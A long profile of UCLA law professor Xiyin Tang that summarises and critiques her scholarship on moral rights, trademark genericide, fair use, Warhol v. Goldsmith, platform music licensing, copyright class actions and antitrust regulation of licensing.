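# Xiyin Tang: from copyright practice to UCLA School of Law

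## Education, early writing and law practice, 2009 to 2020

Xiyin Tang is a professor at UCLA School of Law who writes about copyright, trademarks, online platforms and, more recently, generative AI. According to the law school, she was a lead counsel at Facebook and an associate at two large law firms before joining the faculty in 2020. She is currently researching how intellectual property law should respond to AI and to its effect on the markets for creative work.

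Her job at Facebook is a large part of the reason for the interest in her views on that question. Platforms distribute what their users upload, and much of it contains music, film or images belonging to someone else. A platform's lawyers therefore handle copyright for a company that needs permission. Tang now studies the people whose permission such companies need. Her experience makes her arguments harder to attribute to ignorance of how these companies work, though it does not make them right.

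### Copyright and fair use in brief

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights over it for a limited time, chiefly the rights to copy and distribute it, show or perform it in public, and make new works based on it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. People ordinarily get permission through a copyright license, in which the owner allows a use on stated terms, usually for payment.

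Fair use, the broadest exception in US copyright law, allows some uses of a work without permission. Courts judge it case by case on four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, they often ask whether the use is "transformative", that is, whether it adds a new purpose or meaning. Because fair use is a defense, a user may learn only at the end of a lawsuit whether it applies. The dispute over whether AI developers must pay for the works they train on is largely about whether they need a license or can rely on fair use.

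Trademark law, which figures heavily in Tang's early writing, protects the names, logos and designs that buyers use to recognize who made a product. The protection can last as long as the mark stays in use.

### Columbia, Yale and "The Artist as Brand"

Tang graduated summa cum laude from Columbia University in 2009 with a B.A. in English literature and creative writing, and earned a J.D. from Yale in 2012. At Yale she was editor-in-chief of the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*. She also won the Neale M. Albert Prize for the best paper on art law and, twice, the Nathan Burkan Memorial Prize for the best paper on copyright. UCLA School of Law does not name the winning papers. Its list of her publications begins in 2011 with an article on copyright and postmodernism.

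Tang's most developed work as a student is *The Artist as Brand* (Tang, 2012), a note, or student article, in the *Yale Law Journal*. It defends the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA) on grounds that most of the act's defenders would have disliked. Congress passed VARA to bring the United States into line with the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty that calls for "moral rights", which artists keep after selling a work and even after giving up its copyright. Under VARA, a painter or sculptor can claim authorship of a work, refuse to have their name on work they did not make, and stop alterations that would harm their honor or reputation. If the work is "of recognized stature", the artist can also stop its destruction. The act covers only visual art in single copies or in signed, numbered editions of up to 200. The rights end when the artist dies, and the artist can waive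 them.

Defenders of moral rights usually said that a work of art extends its maker's personality, so harming the work harms its maker. Critics such as the legal scholar Amy Adler replied that art had become a luxury good like any other and deserved no special treatment. Tang agreed with the critics about the art market but argued that because art is now a branded commodity, it needs the protection that other branded commodities already have.

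Tang spends much of the note establishing that picture. She borrows the art historian Martha Buskirk's idea of the "contingent object", a work of industrial materials that a workshop can make and remake from the artist's plans. Dan Flavin built pieces out of fluorescent tubes and issued a signed certificate with a corporate seal for each, because little else distinguished them from ordinary light fittings. Damien Hirst did not paint the spot paintings that sell under his name. In 1989 an Italian collector, asked to lend works by Donald Judd and Carl Andre to a Los Angeles gallery, ordered new ones made instead of shipping the originals, and both artists disowned the results. When buyers can't look for the artist's hand in a work, they rely on the artist's name, much as they rely on a brand when buying a handbag.

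A trademark owner generally loses control of a product once it is sold, but not if a reseller alters it substantially and keeps the old mark on it. Courts have applied this exception to used Rolex watches rebuilt with other makers' parts. Tang compared those cases with that of Bernard Buffet, a French painter who decorated a refrigerator for a charity auction. Some months later he found one panel of it in a sale catalog, described as a painting on metal. The owner had cut the refrigerator into six. Under the personality theory the victim is Buffet, while under Tang's theory the victims include whoever pays for the panel as a Buffet and gets an object he neither produced nor approved, and everyone who already owns a Buffet, because there are now more of them in circulation. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Marina Santilli had argued in 1997 that damage to one work can depress the price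 of an artist's others. Tang added the harm to the buying and viewing public, whom trademark law exists to protect from confusion.

Ordinary copyright and trademark law offer artists limited protection. Copyright mostly controls copies, but in fine art nearly all the money is in the original. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, covers only uses in commerce, so it would probably not apply to a nonprofit museum that exhibits an unauthorized version of a work. It also requires that a name or style already have a public reputation, which excludes young artists who are still building one.

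The theory fits VARA less well than Tang suggests. If moral rights exist to keep buyers from being misled, it is odd that they end when the artist dies, when trade in the work may be most active, and even odder that the artist can waive them without asking the buyers. Tang conceded in a footnote that artists whose work attracts buyers only after their death gain little or nothing from the act, but she did not treat this as a problem for her argument. Her evidence is also mostly about famous artists. She acknowledges that her opening anecdote, in which an artist's assistant buys about $15 worth of brown clothes and the boxed result sells for $40,000, is secondhand.

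Tang called the development lamentable in many ways and described the note as a paper for realists. She returned to the comparison in *Trademark Law and the Contingent Art Object* (Tang, 2024), a short essay for the journal *Grey Room* that uses the artist Takashi Murakami's work for Louis Vuitton as its example.

Her other early articles covered copyright in architecture, land art and other new mediums; copyright and cultural capital; the prosecution of teenagers for sexting; and shame as a criminal law response to bullying.

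### A way around fair use

The 2012 note would give artists more control over what others do with their work and name. In 2016 Tang took up the reverse problem, that of artists and musicians who use other people's brands. Tang, in *Against Fair Use*, argued that the defense on which such artists usually rely serves them badly. (Trademark law has its own fair use doctrine, a close relative of the copyright one.)

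The complaint is partly that a fair use defense is slow, expensive and dependent on the facts of each case, so some artists will drop a project that the law would have allowed. It is also that courts look for a use that comments on the mark, as a parody does, or that transforms it. A painter who puts a Louis Vuitton pattern on a canvas to stand for luxury in general does neither, and may not think of the pattern as an "original" with anything in it to comment on. Tang's view of transformation had shifted somewhat since *The Artist as Brand* four years earlier, when she wanted courts to treat it as the most important factor in fair use claims under VARA. She now saw the demand for it as part of the problem.

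Her alternative was genericide, the doctrine under which a trademark loses protection when the public comes to understand it as the name of a kind of product. Aspirin was once a Bayer trademark, but any manufacturer can now sell the painkiller under that name. Tang proposed that defendants argue that a mark has become generic within a particular market, such as Cristal for champagne in rap or Louis Vuitton for luxury products in art. A fair use ruling protects one song or one painting, whereas a finding of genericness would settle the question by freeing the mark for everyone in that field.

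The proposal looks weakest in its examples. A rapper who names Cristal instead of just saying champagne presumably does so because listeners know that Cristal is a particular and very expensive one. A word that has become generic no longer identifies a particular brand. The article addresses a related objection, that this reasoning might make every famous mark generic.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the defenses that Tang wanted to get away from. Many courts used the Rogers test, under which using a mark in an expressive work does not infringe if the use is artistically relevant to the work and does not explicitly mislead people about the work's source or content. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a case about a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle, the Court limited that protection to uses that do not identify the defendant's own goods. In *Raising the Threshold for Trademark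 Infringement to Protect Free Expression*, Farley and Ramsey also find existing speech protections inadequate, but they propose a broader fair use test, which is nearly the opposite of Tang's remedy. Linford (2024) doubts that courts will adopt their test after the Supreme Court's retreat, and argues that the Constitution does not require it. That retreat does not formally affect Tang's proposal, whatever its chances of adoption, because genericide is a rule within trademark law and does not rest on the First Amendment.

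### The trade dress experiment

Tang thanked the Yale law professor Ian Ayres in both of these articles, and the two then wrote one together that applied the genericide idea to product design. *Consumer Expropriation of Aesthetically Functional Trade Dress* (Ayres and Tang 2021) concerns trade dress, the part of trademark law that protects a product's look or packaging. Buyers may like a design because it identifies the maker or because it looks good. Red soles, for example, can signal that Christian Louboutin made the shoe, or they can simply be attractive. Under the doctrine of aesthetic functionality, a court may refuse to protect a design that gives its owner an advantage unrelated to reputation. Judges have tended to decide for themselves whether a design does this. Ayres and Tang proposed that they rely instead on surveys asking buyers whether they would gain from seeing the same design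 on rival products.

They tested the idea on seven designs, including Louboutin's soles, the dripping red wax on Maker's Mark whiskey, Gucci's diamond motif and Emeco's Navy chair. They randomly assigned each subject one version of the survey questions and compared the groups' answers. In one treatment, called "guidance," subjects received an explanation of what would probably happen if the design lost its protection. Because assignment was random, a difference between guided and unguided answers can be attributed to the guidance.

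Respondents' answers often differed from judges' decisions. A statistically significant majority said they would be better off if other manufacturers could make the Navy chair, although a court had ruled the other way. Large majorities wanted protection for the Louboutin shoe and the Gucci motif to continue, even after reading that it would probably mean higher prices. Both are Veblen goods, which people want partly because they are expensive, and Ayres and Tang interpreted the result to mean that respondents wanted the designs to remain marks of social distinction.

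They called the survey a proof of concept and its results "at best suggestive", which seems right. It shows that researchers can ask consumers the question and that the answers can differ from judges' assumptions. It does not show that people answering a hypothetical question know what would leave them better off, still less that trademark law ought to serve a majority's taste for exclusivity. The analogy with genericide is also strained, because the Lanham Act tests genericness by a mark's primary significance to the public and expressly excludes purchaser motivation, while this survey is about what purchasers want. The results also fit somewhat awkwardly with the 2016 article. If respondents value the Gucci motif because it is exclusive, they do not yet see it as a general sign for luxury, though what they want on a handbag need not determine what the motif means in a painting.

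### Skadden, Mayer Brown and Facebook

By the time the experiment appeared in print in February 2021, Tang was an assistant professor at UCLA. Tang had practiced law between the Yale degree and that appointment, but public accounts of those years are short. According to UCLA School of Law, Tang was an associate at Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom and at Mayer Brown, working on transactions and litigation in the technology, media and entertainment sectors. Stanford Law School, where Tang holds a visiting post, gives nearly the same account.

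Neither profile dates the three jobs or identifies a practice group, client, case or deal. Both describe Tang as "a lead counsel" for Facebook, now Meta, without specifying what she led. Her later articles examine the confidential licenses through which platforms and copyright owners settle what users may post. The profiles do not link these articles to her job at Facebook, so the articles may not reflect what she did there. The two firms and Facebook each employed many lawyers, so their copyright work at the time may not have been hers.

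She continued her scholarship in the meantime. The 2016 article lists her as a lecturer at Yale University and a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, and does not mention a firm. In 2018 she published a book chapter on copyright in land art and, in March, a piece for the legal news service Law360 about the damages in the 5Pointz case, in which graffiti artists sued under VARA over the whitewashing of their murals in Queens.

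## Appointment at UCLA, teaching and work on fair use

Tang was an assistant professor at UCLA when she published two articles on fair use in 2021, *Can Copyright Holders Do Harm to Their Own Works?* (Tang 2021) and *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep* (Tang 2021). Stanford Law School still described her as an assistant professor in a speaker's biography for a 2024 forum. By September 2024, when *Art After Warhol* (Tang 2024) appeared, she was a professor of law, and UCLA School of Law still lists her in that post. Stanford Law School also lists her as Herman Phleger Visiting Professor but gives no dates for the visit. Neither school's profile lists her courses.

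Both schools describe her as having co-written sections of *Nimmer on Copyright*, again without saying which. Judges and lawyers consult *Nimmer*, the leading treatise in the field, to find out what courts have decided. Writing for it largely means reporting the law as it stands, whereas her articles on fair use argue about what the law should be. The two from 2021 mostly favor people and companies that use other people's work, while the 2024 article is much more sympathetic to the people whose work is used.

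### Market harm and the owner's conduct

The fourth fair use factor, market harm, covers both existing and potential markets, but not every loss counts. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court said that a songwriter who loses sales because a savage parody puts listeners off the original song has no claim on that ground. The loss that matters most is substitution, when people take the copy instead of paying for the original.

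Courts have varied in how much weight they give market harm, one of the four fair use factors. The Supreme Court called it the most important factor in the 1980s. After *Campbell*, judges paid more attention to whether a use was transformative, and *Cariou v. Prince* (2013) shows how far that went. Patrick Cariou lost a gallery show after the artist Richard Prince exhibited works made from Cariou's photographs of Rastafarians. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, still found no market harm, because the two men had different buyers. Prince had sold eight of the works for more than $10 million, while Cariou had made about $8,000 from his book. Critics disliked the decision, and courts have since begun to give market harm more weight again.

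Lost license fees are difficult to assess because a copyright owner has lost a fee only if the company that copied the work needed permission, which is the question fair use is supposed to settle. Mark Lemley, a law professor, has called it circular to count these fees as losses, and *Nimmer* contains a similar criticism, though not every scholar agrees. Courts try to limit the problem by counting only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

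Tang proposed that courts look instead at what the owner has done. A court would first decide whether the use was transformative, then ask whether the owner had restricted or devalued the market for the work and so made it harder for the user to pay. The factor would favor the owner if a license was readily available, and the user if the owner had obstructed licensing. She discussed the idea at a scholars' conference in 2018, two years before she joined UCLA.

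Her main example is *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television around the clock and let journalists and other subscribers search for clips from the previous 32 days. Fox had refused its request for a license. The Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes, reasoning that its customers' willingness to pay proved a valuable market existed and that the failed negotiations made no difference. Tang would have let TVEyes obtain Fox's internal correspondence. If Fox refused because it did not want people checking what its anchors had said, the factor should favor TVEyes, since copyright does not exist to protect a broadcaster from fact-checking. If Fox thought the offer was too low, the factor would be neutral. The public record doesn't show which reason applied, because much of the evidence is under seal.

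She treats several other kinds of behavior the same way. Bridgeport Music, which owns a catalog of old songs, brought nearly 500 infringement claims in 2001 alone. Tang argues that an owner who earns money mainly from lawsuits and settlements has no ordinary market to harm. In a dispute over the film *Raging Bull*, the heir to a 1963 screenplay complained to the studio in 1998 but did not sue until 2009, and conceded that she had waited for the film to make money. Other owners are impossible to find. When the Library of Congress digitized a Hannah Arendt collection, about 30 percent of the chosen works carried no copyright information, and staff spent two years researching owners and seeking permissions.

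Her most ambitious example is Pandora, the internet radio service. Pandora asked the music publisher Sony for a list of its songs so that it could remove them if the two sides failed to agree on a price, but Sony withheld the list. In 2014 a federal judge, Denise Cote, found that the rates Pandora had agreed with Sony and Universal, 2.28 and 3.42 percent of its revenue, were not competitive. She used her power under an old antitrust settlement to set a rate of 1.85 percent. Tang suggests that without such settlements, Pandora might have a fair use defense. But a successful fair use defense would mean paying nothing, and Cote only lowered the price. Tang acknowledges this difficulty, and says later in the article that a court could withhold an injunction and in effect set a fee, which looks like the better remedy here.

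Courts have occasionally done a little of what she asks. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) quotes a ruling on the artist Jeff Koons's use of a photograph, in which the court noted that the photographer had never licensed her pictures for use in visual art. Other scholarship leans toward copyright owners. *Fair Use Factor Four* (2024) argues that digital media cause new kinds of harm and that courts should look beyond whether a use substitutes for the original.

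The more basic objection to Tang's proposal is that an exclusive right includes the right to refuse. The Second Circuit protected J.D. Salinger's unpublished letters in 1987 though he did not intend to publish them. Tang leaves some room for refusal by distinguishing owners who obstruct a market from those who stay out of it. An artist may keep work scarce to hold up its price, and an indie band may avoid commercials for fear of losing its fans. But telling these cases apart depends on motive, and proving motive takes internal emails, witnesses and time. Her proposal would probably make fair use slower and more expensive, two faults she found with it in 2016. Penalizing poor ownership records would also be hardest on individual artists and their heirs, who have no licensing department.

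### Copyright as a way to regulate technology companies

In *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep*, Tang argues, roughly, that making platforms buy more licenses may do little for anyone weaker if a few large owners already have so much bargaining power. By "techno-pessimism" she meant the feeling, common by 2021, that a handful of technology companies had come to dominate everything. She thought it was spreading into copyright law, where record labels and music publishers were using it to argue for stronger rights.

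Platforms had benefited from the existing rules. Under notice and takedown, a platform avoids liability for its users' infringement if it removes material when the owner complains. The media company Viacom sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips, which could have cost YouTube more than $10 billion at the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, but YouTube won. Fair use also protected the thumbnails in Google Image Search and the scanning of more than 20 million books for Google Books. In 2019, by contrast, the European Union adopted a copyright directive whose Article 17 makes platforms responsible for what users upload and pushes them to buy licenses.

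Supporters of the European rule often spoke of a "value gap". The record industry first used the phrase for the difference between what YouTube and Spotify paid for music. YouTube could rely on notice and takedown, but Spotify could not, because it chooses its own catalog. The phrase later came to mean the contrast between rich platforms and poor artists. Tang objected that the gap has little to do with a platform's size. The gap is reversed for rights in compositions, as opposed to recordings. Google, the much more powerful company, pays more because Spotify can use a rate fixed under a statute and YouTube cannot do so for its videos.

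She predicted that a rule like Article 17 would strengthen the companies it targeted. Three record companies controlled about 70 percent of the recorded music market in 2016. If licenses become expensive, only the largest platforms can afford them, which creates a bilateral oligopoly, a market with a few big sellers and a few big buyers. The buyers then have a reason to produce their own films and music, and may eventually replace the studios and labels that asked for the rule.

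Amy Kapczynski saw the same history differently, arguing in 2020 that skepticism about strong copyright had helped companies like Google gain their power. Tang replied that copyright payments enrich one large corporation or another, so stronger rights only shift power among them. This is persuasive about Sony and Universal, but photographers, novelists and small labels also own many copyrights and earn income from license fees. As evidence that culture has flourished online, Tang cites the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new songs released each year had tripled and that by some counts film production had grown tenfold. Those figures don't show what the creators earn, a question she took up in later work. Article 17 affected companies including Facebook, her former employer, which is a reason to check her argument carefully, though the market figures come from other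 sources.

### *Warhol v. Goldsmith*

In 1984 *Vanity Fair* licensed a photograph of the musician Prince from Lynn Goldsmith so that Andy Warhol could make an illustration from it. The magazine ran the illustration and credited her. Without telling her, Warhol made a series of works from the photograph, sixteen in all. In 2016 *Vanity Fair*'s parent company, Condé Nast, published a magazine in memory of Prince and paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 for a different image from the series. Goldsmith received nothing and learned of the series only when she saw the magazine.

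When Goldsmith complained, the Foundation sued first, asking a court to declare that Warhol had not infringed her copyright or that his use was fair. It won in the trial court but lost on appeal. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Goldsmith, seven to two.

The Court considered only the first fair use factor and only the 2016 license. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's print were both portraits of Prince that a magazine might license for a story about him, so their purposes were much the same. The license was also commercial, which counted against the Foundation. The remaining question was whether the Foundation had another justification for using this particular photograph. Commenting on the photograph, as a parody would, might have provided one, but Warhol had no apparent interest in doing that. Tang describes the reasoning as a "see-saw" in which the less a new work comments on its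 source, the more its commercial character matters.

The justices did not decide whether Warhol had infringed by making the series. According to *Did the Solicitor General Hijack the Warhol v. Goldsmith Case?* (2024), they read Goldsmith's brief as abandoning that claim. Scholars disagree about what the Court decided. Menell and Mtima (2024), in *Exploring Ramifications of Warhol*, treat the ruling as reinforcing the economic and social empowerment they find in the Copyright Act of 1976. Silbey and Subotnik (2024), in *What the Warhol Court Got Wrong*, argue that the Court confused using a photograph as an artist's reference with making a derivative work (an adaptation that needs the owner's permission).

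### Twenty interviews

Before the ruling, artists' foundations and a museum had warned the Court that a loss for Warhol would threaten the way artists learn to make art. Tang investigated whether artists still worked as these groups assumed. She interviewed 20 people, mostly artists who had shown in museums or galleries, along with four curators, critics and heads of institutions. She finished the interviews before the Court ruled, so no one was responding to the decision.

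Her interviewees cared about who was taking from whom. Danielle Dean had used Nike slogans without permission and felt no guilt, but objected to taking from individuals. Suneil Sanzgiri takes footage from colonial archives, and told Tang that the theft is part of the work's force. Kang Seung Lee redraws photographs by earlier queer artists and usually first asks the family or estate for what he calls their "blessing". He does this for moral reasons, not because a lawyer told him to. Several interviewees thought it lazy to copy a work without commenting on it. Tang tentatively concluded that copyright deters fewer artists than scholars had supposed and that artists' own ethics are closer to the law than is usually assumed.

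Tang acknowledges that 20 people cannot show how common a view is, but the way she found them may be a bigger limitation. An earlier study by Patricia Aufderheide, Tijana Milosevic and Bello had interviewed 100 members of the College Art Association and reported that confusion about copyright was chilling their work. Tang thought that study defined artists too broadly, so she recruited through galleries, museums and other artists. This method favored artists who had succeeded despite copyright, and was unlikely to reach those who had given up a project or a career for fear of a lawsuit.

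Interviewees may also have wanted to sound fair-minded. Tang reasonably answers that the remarks people asked her to make anonymous were criticisms of stars like Warhol and Prince, which suggests that they expected speaking up against copying to hurt them.

One interview supports a different conclusion from Tang's. As a student, Buck Ellison admired some Deutsche Bank advertisements and tried to find the photographers so he could pay to use the pictures. He couldn't trace them, so he hired actors and staged his own, which became the style he is known for. Tang presents this as "creating around" a legal obstacle, with better art as the result. But copyright also stopped a willing buyer from using the pictures, because he couldn't find anyone to pay. In 2021 Tang had treated an untraceable owner as a reason to let the user go ahead.

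The artists' ethics also differ from the law on the point they cared about most, because they excuse taking from the powerful. A court applying *Warhol* asks what the new work is for and whether it comments on the image it borrows, and it has no separate rule for images owned by large companies such as Nike. Dean would probably do well under that test, because her work is about the advertising she takes from. The company's size would not help an artist who used the same advertisement for an unrelated purpose.

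## Work on licensing deals, class actions, competition and insurance

Courts rule on very few online copyright disputes. Companies settle most of them, or prevent disputes by signing licenses in advance. Starting in 2022, Tang wrote several pieces about these arrangements. The first was about lawsuits that end in a license.

### Class actions as licenses

A service that offers millions of songs or books needs permission from many people, including some it can't find. Tang (2022), in *The Class Action as Licensing and Reform Device*, explains the difficulty with an example about land that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed published in 1972. Buyers want to turn 1,000 parcels into a park. Each parcel is worth $8,000 to its owner, or $8 million in all, and the park is worth $10 million to the buyers. A sale would create $2 million in gains to share, but the owners can guess this and hold out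 for a higher price. If enough of them demand more than $10,000 a parcel, the total passes $10 million and there is no park. For land, the law addresses this problem through eminent domain, which removes the owner's right to refuse but requires compensation.

Courts have trouble doing the same in copyright. A judge can deny an injunction and order a royalty, but the owner may choose statutory damages instead, regardless of the actual loss. The judgment also binds only the parties, so other owners can still sue over other songs. A fair use ruling protects the service against nearly everyone, but the owners receive no payment.

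Tang argues that a class action can protect the service and still pay the owners. A few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a court-approved settlement generally binds everyone in that group who doesn't opt out. If the settlement includes royalties for future use, it works as a license from the whole class, including small owners whom the service would never have contacted. Federal courts received 18,731 class actions between 1997 and 2004, and only 35 concerned copyright. Tang counted 23 copyright class actions filed from 1990 to 2000, after only a handful in the previous five decades, and she attributes the increase to digital copying.

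One of them was *Frank Music Corp. v. CompuServe*, which a music publisher filed in November 1993 on behalf of all the publishers that licensed songs through the Harry Fox Agency. CompuServe was among the earliest and largest online services, and its members posted music in its forums. There was then no statute on whether an online service was liable for what its users posted. The publisher alleged hundreds of infringements and demanded at least $100,000 for each, so losing could have cost CompuServe tens of millions of dollars.

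CompuServe settled in 1995 for more than $500,000 and a license. Harry Fox agreed to maintain a database where forum managers could check which songs needed a license. CompuServe agreed to pay royalties at the rate fixed under section 115 of the Copyright Act, which covers copies of musical compositions, and in return got some assurance against future suits.

In 1995 CompuServe also asked Congress for an exemption for services that did not actually know of an infringement, but failed to get one. Its general counsel tried again in 1996, citing the company's experience of "music litigation". In 1998 Congress passed section 512, the notice and takedown law, which gave online services much of what CompuServe had wanted.

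The sequence supports Tang's claim that class actions can prompt legislation, though other companies shared CompuServe's worry. Matthew Sag, another law professor, connects the same statute to lawsuits that Playboy brought against online bulletin boards. The case also gives a reason to doubt class actions as a way of paying creators, since the settlement made CompuServe pay for its users' songs but the statute that followed freed services like it from having to pay.

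Other settlements fit her argument better. The songwriter Sammy Cahn sued Sony in 1990 over digital tape recorders and settled a year later in exchange for a promise to support legislation. The resulting 1992 act required the recorders' manufacturers to pay royalties. In December 2015 the musician David Lowery filed a class action against Spotify, seeking $150 million for unpaid royalties, according to Krista Irons. The court combined his suit with one by the singer Melissa Ferrick. In a 2023 Jotwell review of Tang's article, Jasminka Kalajdzic writes that the case ended with payment for past streams, royalties for future ones and an agreement to build a database of song ownership. Congress adopted similar measures in the Music Modernization Act of 2018.

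Judges may not allow many such suits. In 2013 Judge Stanton of the federal court in Manhattan refused to certify a class of copyright owners against YouTube and called the case a "Frankenstein monster posing as a class action". *Taming the "Frankenstein Monster"* explains that infringement has to be decided work by work, which is hard to do for thousands of works at once. Tang counts any suit filed as a class action, certified or not, and points out that almost all those she studied settled. This only partly answers the objection, because a defendant who expects the judge to refuse certification has less reason to offer a large settlement.

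In 2011 a court rejected the most ambitious settlement, Google's agreement with authors and publishers over its scanned books. Grimmelmann (2011), in *The Elephantine Google Books Settlement*, wrote that its genius, or "evil genius", lay in how it combined separate areas of law. He argued elsewhere that it wrongly released Google from liability for future conduct and would have concentrated market power in Google's hands. Pamela Samuelson thought it usurped the role of Congress. Tang replies, in Kalajdzic's summary, that the court rejected the deal largely because class members objected, whereas outsiders cannot object to a private license. Tang also doubts that Congress is a fairer forum, since large technology companies have more money to spend there.

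Redish, in *The Liberal Case Against the Modern Class Action*, complains more generally that class actions often change substantive law indirectly. Tang describes much the same effect and welcomes it. She can point out that Congress often legislated afterward, although in the Cahn case the litigants had already agreed on what to ask for. Nguyen and Porter take a similar approach in the debate over AI, defending the class action as a tool against developers who train on copyrighted works.

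### Notice and takedown, and the contracts that replaced it

Tang discloses on the first page of *Privatizing Copyright* (2023) that she had been Lead Counsel for Music Licensing at Facebook and had represented Spotify while at Mayer Brown. Neither law school's profile is that specific. The article is about contracts of the kind that Facebook's music licensing lawyers would presumably handle, and Tang says everything in it comes from the public record. The disclosure has no dates, so it does not show whether she worked on any contract she discusses. The disclosure is also relevant to the 2022 article, which treats the Spotify settlement as a success.

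Tang argues that confidential licenses, rather than section 512, now govern most of what users do with other people's music on the largest platforms. In one of her examples, slightly expanded here, a user sets a few seconds of John Lennon's "Imagine" to pictures of a secular world torn apart by war and posts the video on Facebook. Lennon's heirs sued over such a use in a film, and in 2008 a court found it fair because the film was criticizing the song's message.

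Under notice and takedown, the video goes up immediately. The copyright owner has to find it and send Facebook a notice stating a good faith belief that the use is unauthorized. A federal appeals court has held that the owner must consider fair use before sending the notice. Facebook promptly removes the video once it receives the notice. The user can send a counter-notice arguing that the video is criticism, and Facebook puts it back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues, in which case a judge decides.

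Few disputes get that far. Copyright owners use software to send takedown notices in bulk and seldom consider fair use, and platforms mostly comply. Researchers at Berkeley and Columbia found in 2016 that users rarely sent counter-notices.

Under a license, Facebook's Rights Manager software compares the upload with a database of copyrighted works. If it recognizes "Imagine" and the owners have licensed the song, the video normally stays up. The user doesn't need a lawyer or a fair use argument, which is an improvement for most people. But the permission lasts only as long as the use fits the contract. The standard contract that Tang examined lets a music publisher have a video blocked if the songwriter has a "bona fide" objection to it, and makes no exception for fair use. The user is not a party to the contract and can't read it. Facebook can also remove the video without a statutory notice,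 so there may be no record of the removal in the public archives that researchers have relied on to study takedowns.

YouTube's Content ID does something similar with more than 80 million reference files. The copyright owner decides in advance whether YouTube should block a matching video, track its audience, or run advertisements and share the revenue. Most choose advertisements, but those who choose blocking can stop a video before anyone sees it, which section 512 does not let them do.

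Platforms had reasons to pay for licenses even though the statute let them avoid paying. Lawsuits over the meaning of section 512 were expensive. The statute also protects only platforms that don't know about the infringement, and a platform that tracks what people watch to sell advertising has a harder time claiming it didn't know. Kristelia García, who has studied such deals, adds that good relations with copyright owners can bring exclusive content and more revenue.

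Most of what Tang knows about the terms comes from one document. In January 2018 the website Digital Music News published Facebook's standard contract for independent music publishers, which bars publishers from revealing even that it exists. Tang finds three terms in it that change what users may do:

- The songwriter's objection resembles the moral rights that Congress gave only to visual artists.
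- Any use of music by a business account counts as unauthorized. A newspaper that posts a snippet of an album with its review would need a separate license, although the Supreme Court held in 1994 that a commercial purpose does not settle a fair use case.
- Facebook must block videos that play a nearly complete song over a still image, and videos containing five or more nearly complete songs.

The last of these affected many people in 2020, when churches and DJs moved onto Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic and found their broadcasts muted. Facebook said its license terms were confidential and offered only general guidelines. One was that videos with more full-length tracks were more likely to run into limits, though the contract gives the actual number of tracks.

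That match is good evidence that the contract reflected Facebook's actual policy. Her evidence about the major labels is less direct. She infers that their terms are at least as favorable, because large owners insist on clauses guaranteeing them the best terms given to anyone of comparable or smaller size. Press reports on a leaked contract between Sony and Spotify describe such clauses as standard.

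Tang also draws an inference from a redaction in a decision by the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some music royalties. Apple asked the board not to count plays shorter than 30 seconds. The board agreed, but Apple's source for the threshold is redacted in the published decision. Tang concludes that the threshold came from Apple's confidential deals with labels or its own accounting under them. This is plausible, but the redaction shows only that something was confidential.

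Another piece of Tang's evidence partly undercuts her argument. To show how often musicians use their power to object, she cites Don Henley of the Eagles, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2020 that Universal had 60 people filing 200 to 500 claims a week for him and the band. But Henley mentioned claims and "takedown notices", which sounds at least partly like the statutory procedure. If so, owners were still using that procedure alongside the contracts.

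Tang's larger worry is that private terms will change the law. Lost license fees can count as market harm, so when businesses routinely buy licenses they may not need, those purchases become evidence that the licenses were needed. James Gibson, a law professor, called this "doctrinal feedback".

She proposes that Congress require platforms to publish their rules on copyrighted material despite any confidentiality clause, and that no contract be allowed to override fair use. Her model is Germany, where associations of users can sue a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful material. She also suggests class actions by users under state consumer protection laws.

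But fair use is a defense, so it does not oblige Facebook to carry anyone's video. Facebook could still remove the "Imagine" video under its own rules. A law that prevented this would have to give users a right against the platform, which is a much bigger change. Platforms would also have to judge fair use for millions of videos, which Tang concedes is notoriously difficult.

Tang criticizes other scholars for blaming platforms for removals that copyright owners demanded. Her view might be expected from a former Facebook lawyer, but the contract supports it, since it gives the owners' side the power to object.

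### Antitrust control of music licensing

Private licenses tend to favor the companies that own the most copyrights, and a few companies now own a great many. In *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (2024), Jacob Noti-Victor and Tang describe a decade of mergers in recorded music, music publishing, film and television that left only a handful of very large producers. Technology companies that make and distribute content have also been consolidating. Noti-Victor and Tang argue that neither antitrust nor copyright law can deal with this consolidation alone, and they look for a model in the regulation of ASCAP and BMI.

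These organizations license songs for public performance, including on radio, in restaurants and through streaming, and together control about 90 percent of that market. Since the 1940s both have operated under consent decrees, which are court-supervised settlements with the Justice Department. Each must license its whole catalog to anyone who asks. If the two sides can't agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets a reasonable one, as Judge Cote did for Pandora. The department said that before the decrees, a user had to accept whatever terms the organization imposed or face numerous lawsuits.

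The other main control is the compulsory license in section 115, which dates from the days of the player piano. It lets anyone copy a musical composition at a rate set by the Copyright Royalty Board. Until 2018 the board had to consider public goals such as making creative works widely available. The Music Modernization Act required it to estimate instead what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Tang criticized that change in *Privatizing Copyright* because the new standard is based on the assumption that a market price is fair.

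Noti-Victor and Tang favor the decrees for restraining powerful sellers while leaving room for copyright's aims. *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* calls them perhaps the only antitrust regulation to directly incorporate those aims. The article proposes regulating licensing practices in other concentrated content markets, in a way they say should protect both the incentive to create and the public's access to culture.

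Large music publishers want less of this regulation. Starting in 2011, they tried to withdraw only their digital rights from ASCAP and BMI so they could negotiate directly with streaming services, but the courts ruled that the decrees did not allow it. The Justice Department began reviewing the decrees in 2019 and left them in place in 2021, although the head of its antitrust division, Makan Delrahim, had said the free market should be the default.

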